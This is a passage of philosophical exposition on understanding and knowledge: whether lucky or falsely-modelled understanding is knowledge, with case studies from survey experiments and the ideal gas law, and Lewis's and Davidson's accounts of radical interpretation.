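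| | Bad source that happens to be right | Good source among bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Understanding without knowledge | Understanding without knowledge |
| Pritchard | Neither | Understanding without knowledge |
| Grimm | Neither | Both or neither, depending on the details |

*Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck* (Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd, 2019) explains Pritchard's pattern by cognitive achievement, which is success due mainly to the person's own ability. A farmer who sees a sheep and judges that it is one has succeeded through his own observation, even if he could easily have been looking at a big hairy dog.

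This explanation fits the farmer better than the father, since Pritchard credits much testimonial knowledge mainly to the speaker. The father contributes a sense of how bad wiring could start a fire, and he contributes just as much when he listens to the impostor. The variants differ in whether his informant knew the facts. Pritchard's verdicts may still be right, but if they are, understanding depends partly on where the information came from, which Kvanvig denied.

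Some philosophers defend lucky understanding even when the source is bad, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts. Morris argues that people deny that Rebecca understands partly because her book's author didn't, wrongly assuming that a reader can't gain understanding from someone who lacks it. The assumption does look false, since a creationist might teach evolution reliably and to the highest professional standards, and her students could come to understand it. But her lessons are not right by accident, so they don't show that students could learn as much from a lucky invention. Rohwer considers people who unify information from several sources, some good and some bad. If such a person seems to understand, a reductionist can reply that she also knows a good deal, and that she understands as far as this knowledge goes.

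Khalifa (2013) argues in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* that understanding requires reliably evaluating explanations. This requirement would exclude many lucky cases, but it would not clearly exclude the father's conversation with the real officer, because the father might be an excellent judge of explanations who happens to be surrounded by convincing liars.

### A discredited informant

Alison Hills and Finnur Dellsén have a related argument that doesn't depend on how the person acquired her beliefs. Suppose a friend correctly explains how a car engine works, and you follow the explanation. Later you get strong but misleading evidence that your friend is unreliable about cars. Epistemologists say such evidence can defeat knowledge, because you no longer have good enough reason to believe what you were told. Dellsén thinks you still understand the engine, because you correctly grasp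 how it works.

If you keep your beliefs despite the evidence, you can still say what will happen when the fuel pump fails, and it would be strange to deny that you understand anything about engines. If you suspend judgement, you can say only what would happen *if* engines worked as your friend described. By Baumberger's standard, you would then understand the explanation but no longer understand the engine through it.

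Even if you keep your beliefs, it isn't clear that you lose the knowledge. Someone who follows how fuel, spark and piston work together has some reason to accept the explanation besides her friend's word, and she may have seen engines behave as it predicts. To separate understanding from knowledge, Dellsén needs a case where these other reasons are too weak for knowledge but the person still grasps the explanation. Rebecca's case may be a better example than the engine, because a coherent story about the Comanche could easily be false.

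### Asking people about the cases

These arguments rely heavily on what people are inclined to say about particular cases. Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested these inclinations in five online experiments, with 460 participants after exclusions. In the largest, 154 people read one of four versions of the chestnut story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Becky "knows", or that she "understands", why the chestnut exploded. In Grimm's version, where her surroundings make her belief lucky, ratings were about as high as when she saw an ordinary hammer blow. They fell to around the midpoint when she was hallucinating and happened to be right, and were lower still when her belief was false. Ratings of knowledge and of understanding did not differ significantly in any version. The researchers had excluded another 132 people who failed comprehension questions, but including them did not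 change the overall pattern. A further 46 people answered both questions about the two lucky versions, with similar results.

The researchers then tested Kvanvig's cases. He had claimed that a man formed by chance when lightning struck a swamp, with true beliefs about science, would have understanding without knowledge. The 80 people who read about such a man or an ordinary counterpart rated the swamp man slightly lower on both knowledge and understanding. In the fourth experiment, 82 people read about Rebecca, and the accuracy of the other books in the library made no significant difference to their answers. In both conditions, they agreed more readily that she knew than that she understood.

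In the final experiment, 98 people rated a reader whose book was right only by chance, because its author had hallucinated the contents. This lowered the ratings for knowing why the Comanche dominated the plains, understanding why, and understanding the history. It did not significantly lower the ratings for *knowing* the history, so the one clear difference was the opposite of what Kvanvig predicted. An earlier study by Wilkenfeld and the same colleagues found that people tend to say that someone with very little explanatory information has knowledge but not understanding. Ordinary speakers apparently distinguish knowledge from understanding by how much a person can explain, not by luck.

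Carter and colleagues also recruited philosophers. Each of 582 people read one of eight stories, and the researchers analysed the answers of 448. In one story, a scientist called Kate wants to know why a chemical reaction occurred, and by luck she picks up the only instrument that nobody has tampered with. It correctly shows that oxygen was responsible. Participants rated whether she understands why the reaction occurred and whether she has the corresponding propositional knowledge. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7 for Kate's story and another like it, with and without the luck. The last two groups in the table overlap.

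| Participants | Understanding: luck / no luck | Knowledge: luck / no luck |
|---|---|---|
| Less philosophical training | 5.58 / 5.60 | 5.67 / 5.88 |
| Master's degree or doctorate in philosophy | 5.35 / 5.24 | 4.73 / 5.49 |
| High self-rated expertise in epistemology | 4.64 / 5.85 | 3.55 / 5.38 |

The middle row resembles Pritchard's position, since luck lowers the ratings for knowledge but not for understanding. However, in these stories the effect of luck on knowledge ratings did not differ significantly between the more and less trained groups (p = .232), and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. The self-rated experts in epistemology, who numbered only 24, gave lower ratings for both knowledge and understanding when luck was present, as Grimm would. The researchers suggest that these specialists have absorbed the traditional view that understanding is knowledge of causes.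 That may be so, but philosophers in general may equally have absorbed the standard verdict about fake barns. Kvanvig gets little support from ordinary speakers in either study, since most of them don't think that environmental luck takes away knowledge.

### What lucky understanding would prove

If Rebecca understands without knowing, then understanding is not a kind of knowledge, because it can depend on luck in ways that knowledge cannot. But this only concerns how a person may come to understand, and leaves open what understanding consists in. Another reader might find the same book in a library where every book is accurate. She may have exactly Rebecca's beliefs, connect them in the same way and answer the same questions, and she has knowledge. She also has whatever makes Rebecca understand, and for all the argument shows, that may be just a body of true, justified and well-connected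 beliefs. A reductionist could therefore accept the point about luck and keep almost all of the rest of their view.

Even if luck destroys understanding, understanding could still require more than accepting truths. Grimm, for example, holds that luck destroys understanding and that understanding requires an ability as well as the acceptance of truths.

An interpreter can be lucky in the same way. Suppose she wonders why Anna turned back from the corner shop, and happens to ask the only honest neighbour in a street of liars. She learns that Anna wanted milk and had thought the shop was open. She can then work out that Anna would have stayed at home if she had thought it was shut, and her luck doesn't undermine that inference. It matters more when she returns with a question about someone else, because she still doesn't know which neighbour to ask.

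## What a false model of a gas helps us understand

Everything Rebecca believed about the Comanche was true, and the dispute was about her luck. Physicists, however, explain how gases behave using assumptions they know to be false, and they seem to understand gases very well. Knowledge is factive, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true. If people can understand a gas through falsehoods, then perhaps understanding is not factive and therefore not a kind of knowledge.

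### Halving the volume

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature measured from absolute zero, and R a constant that is the same for all gases. Suppose a cylinder with a piston holds two litres of air at one atmosphere. Someone slowly pushes the piston in until the air occupies one litre, and the temperature stays the same. Nothing on the right-hand side of the equation has changed, so P × V must still be 2, and the pressure must now be two atmospheres.

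Someone could do this calculation and have no more idea of why the pressure doubled than the boy had of why his house burned down. Picturing the molecules helps us understand why. The pressure of the air is the combined push of the molecules striking the walls. Because the temperature is the same, they move as fast and strike as hard on average as before. But there are now twice as many molecules in each litre, so twice as many strike each square centimetre of wall every second, and the pressure doubles.

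To derive the law from this picture, physicists treat the molecules as points with no volume and assume that they exert no forces on one another. Real molecules take up space, attract one another at a distance and constantly collide. An idealization is a false assumption that people knowingly keep in a model because it makes the model more useful. Doyle, Egan and colleagues (2019), in *Non-factive Understanding*, point out that these idealizations belong to the molecular model and not to the law, which relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount and has no term for molecules. The law is roughly true of most gases when they are warm and thin, even though the model is false of every gas.

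The derivation shows where the falsehood is needed. Physicists calculate the pressure from a quantity Z, a sum over all the states the gas could be in that gives less weight to states with more energy. If N molecules have no effect on one another, each can be anywhere in the volume V, wherever the others are. Z is then proportional to V multiplied by itself N times:

Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ

Here f(T) depends only on the temperature. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with V, where k is another constant. Since that rate is N/V, P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law with the number of molecules in place of the number of moles. If the molecules attract or block one another, the places open to each depend on where the others are. A far more complicated sum then replaces Vᴺ, and the ideal gas law no longer follows.

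### What would make understanding non-factive

A false theory can give people some understanding without supporting non-factivism. Copernicus thought that the planets move in circles, and he understood their motion better than Ptolemy had, but Kepler's ellipses improved on his circles. A defender of truth can say that Copernicus understood the planets to the extent that his theory was accurate. Doyle and colleagues therefore hold that a falsehood supports non-factivism only if neither dropping it nor replacing it with something more accurate would improve people's understanding. They call the opposing view quasi-factivism, because it allows that falsehoods can provide understanding but holds that something truer would always provide more.

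According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard responds that a physicist can use the model without believing it. She can accept that molecules are points for the purposes of a derivation, as people accept a supposition for the sake of argument. If she believed it, she would understand gases less well, since she would expect to be able to squeeze a gas into as small a space as she liked. This is a good answer to the claim that understanding requires false beliefs, but it doesn't explain why accepting something one knows to be false should help.

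### Three accounts of how the falsehoods help

In *True Enough*, Elgin argues that such "felicitous falsehoods" are useful because they exemplify features they share with the facts. A paint card exemplifies a colour by having it and drawing attention to it, though the card is nothing like a wall in size or weight. In the same way, an imaginary gas of point molecules displays a relation between pressure and volume that real gases nearly share. The model need only be true enough, meaning that its departures from the truth are negligible for the purpose at hand. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin adds that scientists should leave some things out, because too much information hides patterns.

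In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik says the model helps people grasp a causal pattern, a regularity in how changes to one thing affect another. Such a pattern may hold only within limits and have exceptions. Any event fits many causal patterns. If a can of hairspray heats up in a parked car, the rising pressure in the can fits the ideal gas law, and the rising temperature of the car fits the greenhouse effect. On her view, to understand the event, someone must grasp a causal pattern that the event really fits and that bears on what they want to know. They must also grasp roughly where the pattern stops holding. Idealizations help by setting the other causes aside.

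Potochnik thinks this makes understanding non-factive. Someone can understand that the pressure in a balloon doubled because its volume halved and PV = nRT, but they can't know that PV = nRT in the balloon, because it isn't strictly true there. They can know that the balloon fits the pattern. She therefore holds that science lets us understand things like balloons by giving us knowledge of patterns.

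Michael Strevens thinks the falsehoods have a narrower role, which is to mark what makes no difference. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the Crooked Timber blog, summarises his example of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume at a fixed temperature. The standard explanation assumes that molecules never collide. Since the model works anyway, collisions must matter little to the relation between pressure and volume. A physicist who reads the model correctly learns that collisions are irrelevant to the law, which is true, and doesn't conclude that none occur.

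A model's success doesn't by itself show that what it leaves out is irrelevant, because two omissions can compensate for each other. The attraction between molecules lowers the pressure of a gas, and the space they take up raises it. At some temperatures these effects nearly cancel, so a model without either will fit the measurements even though each makes a difference. A physicist can use Strevens's account to interpret a good idealization, but she needs other evidence that the idealization is good.

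Potochnik also disagrees with Strevens about which causes a model may leave out. She allows idealizations of causes that make a difference, as when someone uses the gas law to explain a pressure that differs slightly from the law's prediction because of forces between molecules. Strevens could reply that whether these forces make a difference depends on which fact is being explained. They help to explain why the pressure rose by a factor of 1.99 and not 2, but they make no difference to the fact that it roughly doubled.

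### Taking the falsehoods out

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false parts of these models contribute only convenience. They see no reason to credit a false assumption with any of the understanding if it merely makes a calculation easier or some feature more noticeable, if a more accurate account would support the same conclusions with more effort, and if the assumption works only as far as it approximates that account.

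For gases, the more accurate account is the virial equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The term with B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C for interactions among three, and so on. When the volume is large, these terms are tiny, leaving the ideal gas law. Suppose that B/V is −0.005 in the cylinder before the piston moves, and that the later terms are too small to matter. Halving the volume makes B/V −0.01, so the pressure rises by a factor of 2 × 0.99/0.995, or about 1.99. A physicist can work this out without assuming anything false about the forces between molecules, and she can see that they hardly affect the result. If the terms had not been tiny, the ideal gas model would have misled her about how much those forces matter.

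One might object that without the simple model, people would never have noticed that the forces are irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa reply with a deliberately silly case. Imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by supposing that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. The supposition leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to call it an intellectual achievement for that reason. Sullivan and Khalifa also suggest that people confuse following a model with understanding the phenomenon. A simple model is easier to follow, but that doesn't show that it improves understanding, since many crackpot theories are easy to follow too.

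The best replies come from Doyle and colleagues, including Khalifa, though they note that some of them reject their paper's argument. They observe that physicists get from the virial equation to the ideal gas law by letting the volume and the number of molecules grow without limit, which is another idealization. But physicists need that step only to derive the law exactly, and no real gas obeys it exactly. They can show that the pressure in the cylinder nearly doubles as long as the correction terms are small.

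Their other reply is that the more accurate derivation doesn't clearly provide better understanding. It better explains why the interactions are irrelevant, but the fact that they are irrelevant is easier to see in the idealized derivation, which also uses easier mathematics. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, similarly asks why, if greater truth always brings greater understanding, scientists keep using the ideal gas law when they have more realistic equations. One of these, the van der Waals equation, has a number for the attraction between molecules and another for their size, and both differ from gas to gas. She argues that the ideal gas law shows a pattern common to all these gases that the extra numbers obscure.

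That is a good reason to keep the ideal gas law in textbooks, but the virial equation shows the common pattern too. The terms containing B, C and D shrink as the volume grows, whatever values B, C and D have for a particular gas. The pattern is harder to see in this form, but Sullivan and Khalifa can attribute that difference to convenience.

Helium is a harder case for them. Near absolute zero, liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. If physicists treat the liquid as a gas of non-interacting particles, which is not even approximately true, they can predict such a transition at 3.3 degrees above absolute zero, though it actually happens at 2.17 degrees. According to Doyle and colleagues, a more accurate set of assumptions does not yield the prediction. If that is right, nobody can yet remove the false assumption without losing the prediction. Still, the predicted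 temperature is about 50% too high, and a model can correctly predict that there is a transition without giving its users an understanding of the liquid.

### Foreseeing what a gas will do

Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, offers a different reason to value the simple model. On his criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can foresee its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. Someone who has the molecular picture can do this for a sealed cylinder standing in the sun. The molecules speed up, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Someone who can only plug numbers into the virial equation may calculate the pressure to five decimal places with no idea beforehand whether it will rise or fall.

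This ability resembles what Hills and Grimm thought the boy lacked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, de Regt separates understanding from the mere feeling of it, which had worried Hempel. Intelligibility isn't enough for understanding either, since people can foresee the consequences of a false theory as easily as those of a true one. De Regt therefore also requires explanations to fit the observations and be internally consistent. The idealized model may not meet the consistency requirement. Doyle and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent because a gas could not settle into a state with a definite temperature and pressure without some interaction between its molecules.

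But the ability probably doesn't depend on the falsehoods. Someone could instead think, correctly, that the molecules in ordinary air take up little of the space and that their collisions and attractions hardly change how hard or how often they strike the walls. She could still foresee that the pressure will roughly double when the volume halves and will rise when the container is left in the sun. She would need the false assumptions only to derive the exact law in a few lines of algebra.

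### A false vehicle

John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. Here the object is the air in the cylinder, and the vehicle is the model of point molecules. The case shows that a vehicle of understanding can contain falsehoods. It would show that understanding is non-factive only if what someone grasps about the air through the model were also false. But they grasp that the air's pressure nearly doubled because its volume halved, and that the forces between molecules had little to do with it, both of which are truths a person can know.

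Potochnik anticipates this kind of reply. She grants that an idealized model can be true of a pattern, but says that an account of a real gas should be judged by whether it is true of that gas, and no real gas consists of point molecules. However, the two truths above are about the air in this cylinder as well as about a pattern. She is right that the model as a whole is not true of the air, but nobody who understands the air thinks it is.

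So the gas example gives a reductionist little reason to give up the view that understanding is knowledge. It does count against a very strict version of that view, on which everything a person uses to understand must be true. It also doesn't settle the earlier question about abilities, since a person might accept every truth about the cylinder and still fail to predict what the air in it will do. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that existing examples fail to show that falsehoods contribute to understanding, and the helium case suggests that a better example might be possible.

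### Which falsehoods are harmless

The discussion suggests testing any false assumption in a model by asking whether a more accurate one would lead to the same conclusions about what depends on what. If it would, the false assumption is harmless, and replacing it loses only convenience. If the false assumption leads people to wrong answers about what would have happened under other conditions, it misleads them about these dependencies. The result depends on what they want to explain, as Potochnik's point about purposes would suggest.

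| False assumption | Harmless in explaining | Misleading in explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gas molecules exert no forces on one another | Why halving the volume of a thin gas nearly doubles its pressure | Why a gas turns to liquid when it is cold enough |
| Gas molecules have no volume | The same | Why a very dense gas is so hard to compress further |
| A population of animals is infinitely large | How natural selection spreads a trait | How chance makes a trait common in a small population |

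The last row is Potochnik's example. Biologists assume an infinite population so they can ignore genetic drift, the effect of chance on which traits become common. The assumption is useful even when drift has had some influence, as long as drift hasn't overwhelmed selection, but it is useless for studying drift.

People can't always apply the test by examining the model. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two types of people on a checkerboard, each of whom moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own type. The board ends up segregated, although nobody on it wanted that. The model is highly intelligible by de Regt's standard, but it falsely assumes that everybody is free to move at no cost, whereas the law in Baltimore once prohibited integration. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that researchers had to survey residents about their preferences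 to show that such preferences contribute to segregation in real cities. If the evidence had shown that racist institutions and prejudice caused all the segregation, the checkerboard would have identified only a possible cause.

*Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues more generally that many of the best scientific models don't divide into accurate parts that represent what matters and false parts that distort only what is irrelevant. If a model's assumptions work only in combination, it may be impossible to replace one and keep the rest. Researchers can then test the model only as a whole, by changing the conditions and checking whether it still gives the right answers.

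Physicists can test the gas model so thoroughly because they can compare it with the virial equation. Someone who attributes a tidy set of beliefs to a friend, or explains an AI system with a much simpler model, often has no such equation. They may have to rely on whether their account correctly predicts what the friend or the system does in a new situation.

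## Working out what Karl believes from the facts about him

An interpreter usually has only a few remarks and some behaviour to go on. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines one who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the charge of every particle in his body, and what he would have done under other conditions. From these facts, she must work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. The interpretation is *radical* because she starts with no knowledge of any of these things.

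A solution has three parts: Karl's beliefs and desires expressed in our language, the same beliefs and desires expressed in his, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis's sample of Karl's speech is in Pig Latin, so the interpreter might discover that Karl believes that snow is white, and that he would express this as "ownsnay isyay itewhay". Beliefs and desires come in degrees, so a typical entry might be that at noon on Tuesday Karl believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence.

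Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the facts about someone's mind. He uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question, not to propose a practical way of finding out about people. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, want or mean.

### Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter

Earlier versions of the problem gave the interpreter less evidence. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit parts" fits the occasion equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one. Quine thought that only speakers' dispositions to behave could settle what their words mean. According to Byrne's *Interpretivism*, Quine argued that they don't,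 and concluded that there are no facts about meaning.

Donald Davidson named radical interpretation in 1973. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes Davidson's interpreter as restricted to behaviour, whereas Lewis's can also use facts about what happens inside Karl's head. But Davidson allows his interpreter slightly more than behaviour, since she may know which sentences a speaker holds true before she knows what they mean. Byrne objects that holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so she starts with some knowledge of the speaker's attitudes.

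Suppose a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby and not otherwise. The sentence could mean that it is raining, in which case he is usually right about the weather, or that it is dry, in which case he is wrong every time. What he holds true depends on what the sentence means and on what he believes, so the interpreter has one kind of evidence and two unknowns. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) therefore requires a theory to give the meanings and some of the beliefs together. Davidson rules out the second possibility with a principle of charity, under which the interpreter must interpret speakers so that they are mostly right by her own standards.

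### Lewis's constraints

Lewis also includes a principle of charity as one of six constraints on a solution. He takes all six from common sense about how people's beliefs, desires and words normally fit together.

Lewis's version of charity says that an interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want. If all the books Karl has read say that whales are fish, it is more charitable to attribute that mistake to him than a truth he has had no reason to accept. The interpreter therefore shouldn't simply attribute her own beliefs to him. Lewis suggests that a single method of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Similarly, a single set of basic values should lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his. The match is only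 rough because training also affects people's methods and values. For example, Karl may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisation or to like raw eel.

According to the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to spell this out with decision theory. A *utility* is a number for how much someone wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that the action will lead to it. Whatever Karl does should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could have done. The interpreter starts with a purely physical description of Karl's behaviour, such as that his fingers move along a certain path, and can't assume that he is signing a cheque, since that would already attribute intentions to him.

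The other four principles concern language:

- *Truthfulness:* Karl should want to utter a sentence only when it is true, and should expect others to want the same.
- *Generativity:* a finite and preferably simple set of rules should give the meanings of all his sentences.
- *Manifestation:* his dispositions to speak should normally reveal what he believes.
- *The triangle principle:* his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

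Suppose that on a grey morning light from dark clouds reaches Karl's eyes, his hand closes around an umbrella, and he utters "ainray". In the procedure Lewis favours, the interpreter would proceed like this:

1. She works out Karl's beliefs and desires using charity and rationalization. Given those clouds, he ought to expect rain. If he expects rain and wants to stay dry, he has a good reason to take the umbrella. For now, "ainray" is just one more movement of his body to explain.
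2. She uses these attitudes to interpret his words. If he wants to utter "ainray" only when rain is coming, and thinks that other speakers want the same, it probably means that rain is coming.
3. She uses the triangle principle to express his beliefs and desires in his own language.

Lewis contrasts this with a method he bases on Davidson's, which infers Karl's beliefs mainly from what Karl is disposed to say. Lewis thinks this method neglects what people reveal in other ways. Karl might never mention the weather, for instance, but still take an umbrella. If neither procedure works, the interpreter can try to satisfy all six principles at once. An all-knowing interpreter could do this by testing every possible complete solution.

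### One choice and two explanations

A single choice often fits several combinations of belief and desire. Suppose someone gives Karl a ticket that wins him a bicycle if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and he is indifferent between keeping the ticket and swapping it for a radio. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 for him and the radio has a utility of 4, the ticket must be worth 4 as well. His credence in rain could then be 0.8 and the bicycle's utility 5, since 0.8 × 5 = 4, or his credence could be 0.5 and the bicycle's utility 8, since 0.5 × 8 = 4.

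Another choice may tell them apart. Suppose he can also have a ticket that wins the bicycle if it *doesn't* rain. If his credence in rain is 0.8, this ticket is worth only 0.2 × 5 = 1 to him, and he will prefer the first one. If his credence is 0.5, it is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, and he won't mind which he has.

Even if Karl prefers the first ticket, which supports the credence of 0.8, the interpreter can still choose different numbers for his utilities. She might double them all and add 30, so that nothing is worth 30, the radio 38 and the bicycle 40. The first ticket is then worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38, still the same as the radio, and no other comparison changes. In reply to worries about indeterminacy, Davidson says that rival schemes of interpretation may differ only as temperature scales do. Someone who says it is 20 degrees Celsius doesn't disagree with someone who says it is 68 degrees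 Fahrenheit. Chalmers makes the related point that degrees of desire have no obvious absolute scale.

This is a good reply when only the utilities have been rescaled, but some rival schemes differ in a more important way. The second ticket separated the two explanations only because we assumed that Karl wants the bicycle equally in wet and dry weather. Without that assumption, a credence of 0.5 can fit all the same choices as a credence of 0.8:

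| Credence in rain | Utility of bicycle if wet | Utility of bicycle if dry | Value of rain ticket | Value of dry ticket | Value of a certain bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If the interpreter adjusts the utility of the radio in the same way, to 6.4 in wet weather and 1.6 in dry, it is still worth 4 overall. She can do this for any other prize too, so she cannot tell from Karl's choices among such tickets which row is right. But the rows give Karl different opinions about the weather, not just different scales for the same opinion, since he thinks rain is likely in the first and as likely as not in the second.

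Karl's choices are equally reasonable in both rows, so the rationalization principle can't determine which row describes him, but charity can. If he has just heard a reliable forecast of an 80% chance of rain, his credence ought to be about 0.8, and he has no obvious reason to want a bicycle four times as much in wet weather. The example helps explain why Lewis requires more than rational choice. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that philosophers can't use the existing decision-theory theorems that derive credences and utilities from preferences to show that radical interpretation is possible.

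Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy may remain. There may be several equally good ways of dividing Karl's sentences into meaningful parts. Perhaps no scheme fits every constraint perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and several compromises are equally good. But Lewis refuses to believe that two schemes could fit all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs or desires, or about when Karl's sentences are true. If someone proved that the constraints he lists allow this, Lewis would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints.

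McCarthy finds that the constraints suggested by Davidson and Lewis allow many incompatible interpretations of even a simple language, if they allow any. Lewis's position is hard to refute, because he can always treat such a result as evidence of a missing constraint. But the position isn't empty, since charity was such a constraint in the bicycle example, and people plainly use it when they interpret one another.

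### Believing and being interpretable as believing

According to interpretationism, to have a belief or desire is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that the correct scheme for interpreting Karl is the one that works best for his kind in general, such as human beings. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A certain state of its hardware counts as storing a particular number because of what that state does in calculators of the same model. A defective calculator may be in that state without the usual effects, but we would still say that it has stored the number. Similarly, Karl might be in the state that counts as wanting fame in people generally, and so want fame, even if nothing he does suggests it.

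Byrne attacks a version of interpretationism that gives an interpreter's judgement a larger role. It says that a person has a given belief if and only if an ideal human interpreter with the right information would be disposed to attribute it to them. Byrne finds this view in Davidson and in Daniel Dennett, who ties belief to predictable patterns in behaviour, but not in Lewis. He makes three main objections:

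- *An unnoticed belief.* Someone out walking glimpses a rabbit, thinks "a rabbit", shows no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. He definitely had the belief, since he would have mentioned the rabbit if he had met a hunter, but his actual behaviour was the same as if he had never seen it. The interpreter would have to know what he *would* have done, and ordinary observers don't have a vast stock of such knowledge.
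- *A belief that nobody is watching.* Someone with extraordinary senses has overwhelming evidence that no one is observing him, and believes this. If an interpreter came to observe him, however discreetly, he would notice and lose the belief. So no observer could find out that he has it.
- *An unfamiliar language.* Nothing guarantees that even an ideal human interpreter could learn every speaker's language by observing that speaker.

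These objections are strong against a view that relies on an observer being present, but they do little to undermine Lewis's view, which requires no observer and includes what Karl would have done among the physical facts.

McGinn (1986) raises a different objection, to charity itself. *Radical interpretation and epistemology* argues that if interpretation had to be as charitable as Davidson thinks, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which is absurd. Lewis can answer this more easily than Davidson because his version of charity allows for misleading evidence. If Karl's experiences had been misleading all his life, Lewis's interpreter could attribute many false beliefs to him.

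### Whose knowledge counts

Timothy Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, proposes a version of charity on which words and thoughts refer to whatever would maximise knowledge, rather than truth. Al-Khalfa, in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, quotes one of his later examples. Emanuel sees Celia, a stranger, in the distance, and confidently guesses her life story from her face. All of it is false of Celia but, by coincidence, true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. An interpreter who only tried to make as many of Emanuel's beliefs true as possible would have to say that by "she" he means Elsie, but he obviously means Celia. Williamson's principle gives the right answer because Emanuel knows something about Celia, such as that she is standing in front of him, and nothing about Elsie.

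Al-Khalfa argues that the principle goes wrong elsewhere. Suppose someone knows a butcher called Jones, and one day she sees Smith raking leaves and mistakes him for Jones. If she studies Smith closely all day, she may learn far more about him than she knew about Jones, and express it all in sentences that use the name "Jones". If the best interpretation is the one on which the largest number of her sentences express knowledge, "Jones" now refers to Smith when she uses it, which seems wrong. Counting the truths she knows instead of the sentences avoids that result but produces ties in other cases.

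Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, proposes instead that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which they are best *disposed* to know. Someone at a station will usually learn more about the trains by reading the timetable boards than by listening in on the staff, even though the boards are sometimes wrong. So, all else being equal, an interpretation on which she relies on the boards is better than one on which she relies on what she overhears.

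The knowledge in these theories belongs to the person being interpreted, so they do not imply that an interpreter should seek knowledge rather than understanding. Emanuel is thinking of Celia because of what he knows, whether or not anyone interprets him. An interpreter may want only to know whom he means, or may want to understand why he invents life stories for strangers. Williamson's principle is compatible with either aim.

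### Whether the interpreter has to understand Karl

Lewis begins by imagining that we want to come to know Karl "as a person", but Lewis's procedure produces a list of Karl's attitudes and of what Karl's sentences mean. Someone could memorise such a list without seeing how its entries bear on one another. One might reply that nobody could know even a single entry without understanding Karl. Siantonas explains that interpretationists are holists. On their view, a neighbour's word "dog" refers to dogs because this is part of the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of her. If each attribution is correct only as part of the best overall interpretation, it may seem that an interpreter must grasp the whole to know any part. The bicycle example gives this some support, since we could infer nothing definite about Karl's credence in rain from his choice until we knew how much he wanted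 the bicycle.

However, what makes an attribution correct may differ from what someone needs in order to know it is correct. A banknote is worth ten pounds because of what millions of people are willing to do with it, but a child can know its value without knowing anything about those people. Similarly, a visitor can learn from Karl's wife that he expects rain without knowing why he expects it or what he will do about it. The visitor is much like the boy who learned from his father that faulty wiring had caused the fire.

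The holist's argument applies better to Karl's wife. If she infers from his picking up an umbrella that he expects rain, she has to assume that he wants to stay dry and isn't taking the umbrella to a friend who left it behind. If he tells her, she has to assume that he is sincere. So she needs some grasp of how his attitudes fit together, though she needn't understand his politics or his taste in music. Holism supports the fairly modest conclusion that people who interpret someone at first hand need to understand part of that person's mind, while others can learn from them by testimony.

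Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, helps to show how much understanding this might involve by distinguishing mindreading from interpreting. Mindreading is keeping track of which beliefs someone has and what those beliefs should lead her to do. Interpreting also involves knowing why she should have those beliefs and why they should lead to those actions. Butterfill compares the mindreader to someone who can follow a map to Bielefeld University but treats it as a brute fact that following the map gets her there, because she doesn't know that it works by representing the town.

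Suppose Molly takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will keep her dry. A mindreader can tell that Molly has a belief that leads people who want to stay dry to take umbrellas. But the mindreader can't explain why the belief should lead Molly to do this rather than call a taxi, because for the mindreader a belief's truth just consists in the success of the actions it should lead to. An interpreter can explain this by saying that Molly believes *that taking an umbrella will keep her dry*.

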